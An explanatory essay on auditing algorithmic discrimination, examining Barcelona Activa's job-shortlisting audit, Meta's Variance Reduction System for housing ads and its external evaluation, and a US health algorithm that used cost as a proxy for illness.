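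Averaging can explain only part of the result in Barcelona, where women had almost no advantage in low-paid jobs to offset the gap elsewhere. Given the shortlisting rates for full-time and part-time jobs, women's overall rate would have equalled men's only if about 90% of women's entries had been for part-time jobs. The yearly figures also show an overall gap in shortlisting, so some of the gap seems to have closed later, when employers chose from the shortlists.

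For example, suppose analysts shortlist 100 of 1,000 women and 120 of 1,000 men, and employers then hire 18% of the shortlisted women and 15% of the shortlisted men. Both groups end up with 18 jobs, although employers considered 20 fewer women. Employers could hire women at the higher rate without favouring them. If analysts held women to a higher standard, the shortlisted women would be stronger candidates on average, and an impartial employer would hire a larger share of them. Equal final results can therefore come from unequal treatment earlier in the process.

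The final figures are also the least reliable part of the record, because Barcelona Activa does not systematically collect employers' decisions. There may also be few hires, since analysts forwarded only about 0.5% of Spanish candidates' entries to employers, which suggests a few thousand hires at most. With 2,500 hires, the 95% range for the 1.7-point drop in women's share would run from roughly zero to 4 points.

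### What the Barcelona records can support

Nobody over 55 appears in the data, although they make up 15.6% of Barcelona's active labour force. Galdón-Clavell considers three explanations: the service failed to register older people, searches or employers' requirements excluded them, or someone removed them when preparing the data. The last seems most likely, since it would be remarkable if a public employment service had no candidates over 55 in five years. An impact ratio cannot be used to detect the missing age group, because a group with no entries has no selection rate.

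The evidence of a disadvantage for non-binary candidates is suggestive but weak. Analysts shortlisted ten of the 285 entries from non-binary candidates (3.51%), compared with 11.89% of men's. The audit found that none of the 285 reached an employer, but at the forwarding rate for Spanish candidates, the expected number would be only one or two, and the chance of none would be about 23%. The 285 entries may also come from far fewer people.

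Repeated entries for the same candidate affect every comparison in the audit, because its significance tests treat entries as independent. Ten entries for one candidate provide less information than one entry for each of ten candidates, so the very small p-values overstate the certainty. Still, gaps this large in so many entries are unlikely to be pure chance.

A more serious limit is that the audit lacked data on qualifications, skills and experience, so it cannot show whether equally qualified women and men had the same chance. Education might account for some of the gap. Analysts shortlisted candidates with higher education about 40% less often than high school graduates, perhaps because many vacancies were for entry-level jobs. Several of the higher education categories were about 60% women, so a preference against overqualified candidates would lower women's shortlisting rate even if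 analysts ignored sex. Candidates' preferences could also help explain the full-time gap. Galdón-Clavell rules this out because analysts do the matching, but analysts may take account of the hours a candidate wants, and one of the audit's charts refers to the "role applied to".

Some of the audit's numbers are inconsistent. It reports that 24% of records lack gender information, but also that women and men each have more than 240,000 entries, which would leave under 4% of entries without a gender. The 24% may refer to candidates' profiles instead of entries. Men's shortlisting rate is below 9.5% in every salary band but 11.89% overall, so the salary comparison must omit many entries with higher rates. The figures for candidates from outside the EU are even harder to use, because a forwarding rate of 0.077% requires at least about 1,300 entries and the audit gives the group's size as 242.

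The records also cannot show whether the software or the analysts caused the gaps. TalentClue lets analysts filter by sex and age, but nobody recorded which filters or keywords they used, and the company did not disclose how it ranks candidates. Removing those two filters would be a sensible precaution, but the effect cannot be predicted from these data.

The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates narrowed from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to under 1.3 in 2022. The overall shortlisting rate also halved, from about 18% to 9%, which would have halved the gap even if the ratio of women's rate to men's had stayed the same. If the two groups were of equal size, that ratio rose from roughly 0.69 to 0.87, so women's position relative to men improved too. The ratio of 0.786 for mid-paid jobs pools all five years, so it may not describe the service at the end of that period.

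Galdón-Clavell works at Eticas, an auditing company, and the audit uses the company's own method. Its recommendations include continuous monitoring with support from independent evaluation providers, a service that a company like Eticas could sell. This does not make the findings wrong, but it is a reason for someone else to repeat the analysis, ideally with data on qualifications.

### How Meta adjusts the audience for housing ads

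People can also miss an opportunity because they never see it advertised. In June 2022, the US government sued Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, alleging that its algorithms discriminated in deciding who saw housing ads. The parties settled within a week. According to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)*, Meta paid the Fair Housing Act's maximum penalty of $115,054 and agreed to build what it calls the Variance Reduction System.

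Whenever there is space to show a user an ad, Meta holds an auction. The ad with the highest total value wins:

> total value = advertiser's bid × estimated chance that the user acts on the ad + quality score

If Meta's model expects women to click on an ad more often than men, the ad will win more auctions for women's attention, even if the advertiser wanted to reach everyone. The new system counteracts this in five steps:

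1. It takes the people who fit the advertiser's targeting and have seen any ad on Meta in the past 30 days. Each group's share of all the ad impressions these people received is the baseline. (An impression is one showing of an ad.)
2. As the housing ad runs, it calculates each group's share of that ad's impressions.
3. It compares the two sets of shares using the formula below.
4. It raises the ad's bid for users who would probably bring the shares closer together, and can lower it for users who would probably push them apart.
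5. It updates the measurements and repeats the process until the ad stops running.

> variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |share of this ad's impressions − baseline share|

If the baseline is 50% women and 50% men, and 60% of the ad's impressions go to women and 40% to men, the variance is ½ × (10 + 10), or 10%. Moving a tenth of all impressions from women to men would reduce it to zero. The measure is a form of demographic parity among the people the advertiser targeted and is unrelated to statistical variance.

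Users tell Meta their gender, but Meta has to estimate their race from surnames and locations. In *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023) explain that the part of the system that adjusts bids never receives an individual's gender or estimated race. It uses a numerical summary of the user, together with noisy totals showing which groups the ad has underserved.

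These researchers, all of whom worked at Meta, ran a two-week live test. Both raising and lowering bids cut the share of ads with a gender variance above 10% by 76%, and the share with a race variance above 10% by 54%. When the system could only raise bids, the reductions were 54% for gender and 30% for race. Lowering bids for groups that already saw the ad more often therefore contributed a good deal to the result.

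### What Meta had to achieve

The settlement's compliance measure is coverage, which is the share of housing ads whose variance is within a limit. These are the targets and results for ads with at least 300 impressions between May and August 2024:

| Measure | Target | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance of 10% or less | 90.2% | 93.7% |
| Sex, variance of 5% or less | 78.3% | 86.3% |
| Estimated race, variance of 10% or less | 80.1% | 83.8% |
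| Estimated race, variance of 5% or less | 56.8% | 64.0% |

The figures come from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024). Meta proposed Guidehouse, a consulting firm, as the reviewer, and the Justice Department accepted it. Meta also met the separate targets for ads with more than 1,000 impressions. The margin was narrower in late 2023, when Guidehouse reported that 81.3% of ads met the 10% limit for race.

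Guidehouse recalculated the results from totals that Meta supplied and got exactly the same percentages. It also tested Meta's calculation on artificial data and concluded that the noise, sampling and race estimates did not affect compliance. These checks are good evidence that Meta calculated the agreed measure correctly, but weaker evidence about who saw the ads, because Guidehouse ran no ads of its own and had to accept Meta's totals.

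Austin (2023), then Meta's vice president of civil rights, wrote in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* that the results met the standards Meta had agreed with the government, and that the company had voluntarily extended the system to US job and credit ads. According to the Justice Department, the agreement provided for court oversight until June 27, 2026.

### Counting impressions instead of people

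*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) then examined whether meeting the targets gave more people access to housing ads, and found that the settlement does not require such an increase.

Their simplest example is an ad that Meta shows once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman. Men and women each receive half the impressions, so the variance is zero if the baseline is also even. But the ad's reach, the number of different people who see it, is 100 men and one woman. The baseline also counts impressions rather than people, so a user who saw 1,000 ads in the past month counts ten times as much as one who saw 100.

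Repeated ad impressions have some value because people often overlook an ad the first time, but for someone looking for a home, the first impression matters much more than the hundredth.

Coverage also gives every ad equal weight, whether it has 1,000 impressions or a million. Under the 81% target for race, Meta could leave 19% of ads with more than 1,000 impressions outside the limit. Comparable data on housing ads were not public, so Imana and colleagues used a sample of about 33,000 political ads and found that the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all impressions. Meta could therefore meet the target while most impressions came from ads outside the limit. Imana and colleagues did not find that Meta had done this, and coverage in 2024 was slightly higher for ads with more than 1,000 impressions than for the full set. But 1,000 impressions is a small number for an ad, so this comparison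 is weak evidence about the largest campaigns.

The settlement also allows levelling down, which makes groups equal by reducing what the better-off group receives without helping the other. Suppose an ad reaches 600 women and 400 men. A platform could change this to 500 of each or to 350 of each. Either change closes the gap, but the second shows the ad to 300 fewer people and leaves men worse off than before.

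### Testing the system with paired ads

Imana and colleagues tested the system by running the same ads with and without it. They used ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services, and labelled one copy of each as housing, which switches the system on. They could not use real housing ads because Meta requires advertisers to label all of those as housing.

Each ad ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20. The researchers drew the audiences from North Carolina voter records, with equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men. They gave the two copies of an ad separate audiences so that the copies would not bid against each other. Because Meta does not report the race of people who see an ad, the researchers used Black voters from some parts of the state and white voters from others, and inferred race from where the ad appeared. They tested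 six ads separately for race and gender, with three repetitions, for a total of 36 pairs.

The system reduced variance from above 10% to below 10% in all 18 pairs that tested race. It had less to correct for gender, where variance without it was already below 5% in 15 of 18 pairs.

However, the copies labelled as housing reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12%. With a fixed budget, the drop in reach explains most of the rise in cost. If $20 normally reaches 1,000 people, a 9.8% drop leaves 902, or about $22 per 1,000.

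For the hair product, the researchers also compared reach by group. In four of six pairs, both groups saw the ad less often when the system was on. In a fifth, one group's reach fell substantially without a corresponding gain for the other. This is direct evidence of levelling down, but it comes from one ad that the researchers chose because they expected it to favour Black women. A correction to some of the figures for men did not change the paper's conclusions.

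The voluntary extension to jobs and credit appeared to have much less effect. Without the system, 60% to 65% of the hair ad's impressions went to Black users. Labelling it as a housing ad reduced this to 43% or 44%, close to the estimated baseline of 42%, while labelling it as a job or credit ad left it at 55% to 60%. That comparison also used only one ad, repeated three times, but it is a reason not to assume that the system gives the same protection in all three categories.

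The baseline estimate is a weak point. The researchers did not have Meta's data, so they used the average result of all the ads labelled as housing. Those ads were bound to look fairly close to a baseline calculated from them. This is less worrying because, in a separate check, the audiences that Meta matched to real accounts were about 43% Black and 45% male, nearly the same as the estimated baseline of 42% and 45%. The findings on total reach and cost don't depend on the baseline, though they could partly reflect differences between the separate audiences or some other effect of the housing label.

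Meta last revised its public update in December 2023, before the evaluation, so the update does not address these criticisms. Meta's strongest defence is probably that it met the impressions-based measure the government had agreed to.

### Splitting the budget

Imana and colleagues tested whether the higher cost was necessary for fairness. They split the $20 equally among four campaigns, one each for Black women, Black men, white women and white men, and compared the combined result with a single $20 campaign using Meta's system. Across 36 comparisons, splitting the budget usually reached more people in every group, at a lower cost per person.

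This shows that an advertiser can sometimes get a more even audience without losing reach, but the approach is not a ready replacement. Equal budgets do not guarantee equal numbers of people, because some groups cost more to reach, and the number of campaigns multiplies with each added characteristic. Meta also prohibits housing advertisers from targeting by gender, so it would have to split the campaigns itself. It would then be explicitly sorting people by gender and estimated race, which the current system avoids when bidding and which could create new legal and privacy problems.

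A simpler change would be to keep the system but measure reach instead of impressions, with a rule that total reach must not fall. *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025) recommends both focusing on reach and banning levelling down. The explainer, published by the advocacy group Upturn with feedback from two of the evaluation's researchers, also notes that Meta's system covers only race and gender, not disability, national origin or combinations such as race and gender together.

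### Predicting cost instead of illness

A system can include the right people from every group and still predict the wrong thing. The best-known example comes from US health care, where many hospitals and insurers used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for care-management programmes, which give extra help to people with complex needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied the algorithm using records of about 6,100 Black and 43,500 white patients at a large academic hospital.

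The algorithm predicted patients' medical costs without using race, and Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs. An auditor who checked the scores for calibration within each group, using costs as the outcome, would have found little wrong.

But Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. At the score that automatically qualified patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Cost was a proxy target, a recorded quantity that stands in for the one the institution cares about. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, calls this use of cost a flawed design choice. The proxy failed because the health system spent about $1,800 less a year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Part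 of the reason for this gap was that Black patients had less access to care.

Suppose a year of treatment costs $2,000 per condition for white patients and $1,600 for Black patients, and the programme admits anyone with expected costs of at least $8,000. A white patient qualifies with four conditions, while a Black patient needs five. This disparity would remain even if the predictions were perfect, so more cost data or a more accurate model would not help.

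Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer programme by replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained new models on the hospital's data to predict different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-scoring patients when the target was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions.

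Doctors had a say in who joined the programme and could have corrected the scores, but they made up for only a small part of the disparity. A person who reviews a model's output may have information the model lacks, but usually sees some patients as a higher priority because the model ranked them higher. Similarly, an analyst in Barcelona could not shortlist a candidate whose profile the search never returned.

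The researchers then worked with the algorithm's developer on national data covering about 3.7 million patients. Using a target that combined predicted costs with predicted health reduced the excess illness among Black patients, compared with White patients with the same score, by 84%. The problem was therefore fixable, but the test does not show how many health systems changed their programmes. In 2024, the US health department adopted a rule requiring federally funded health organisations, from May 2025, to make reasonable efforts to identify and reduce discrimination from such tools.

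Chronic conditions are a better prediction target than cost, but they are still a proxy for health needs. A patient who rarely sees a doctor has fewer recorded diagnoses as well as lower bills, so records of illness may also understate the needs of people with poor access to care.

### Wrong average, wrong unit, wrong target

The Barcelona audit found gaps that an average had hidden, Meta's measure used the wrong unit, and the health algorithm had the wrong target. Detecting each problem requires different data. Barcelona Activa could have found the gap in mid-paid jobs by splitting records it already had. Meta already tells advertisers how many people an ad reaches, so changing the unit would mainly require a new agreement, although the breakdown by race would still rely on estimates. Detecting the health algorithm's wrong target took more effort, because someone had to doubt that cost measured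 need and then compare the scores with medical records.

Fixing one of these problems does not fix the others. If the auditor of the health algorithm still compared costs, breaking the results down by age, sex and neighbourhood would not have revealed how ill Black patients were. Measuring reach instead of impressions would not show whether Meta's average across all housing ads hid a gap in ads for better homes.

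One system's records can also have several of these problems. Barcelona's records pool different jobs, and they count pairings of candidates and vacancies instead of people. If ten women each appear on one shortlist and one man appears on ten, the records show ten places for women and ten for men. A place on a shortlist is also only a proxy for getting the job, which is what the candidates wanted.
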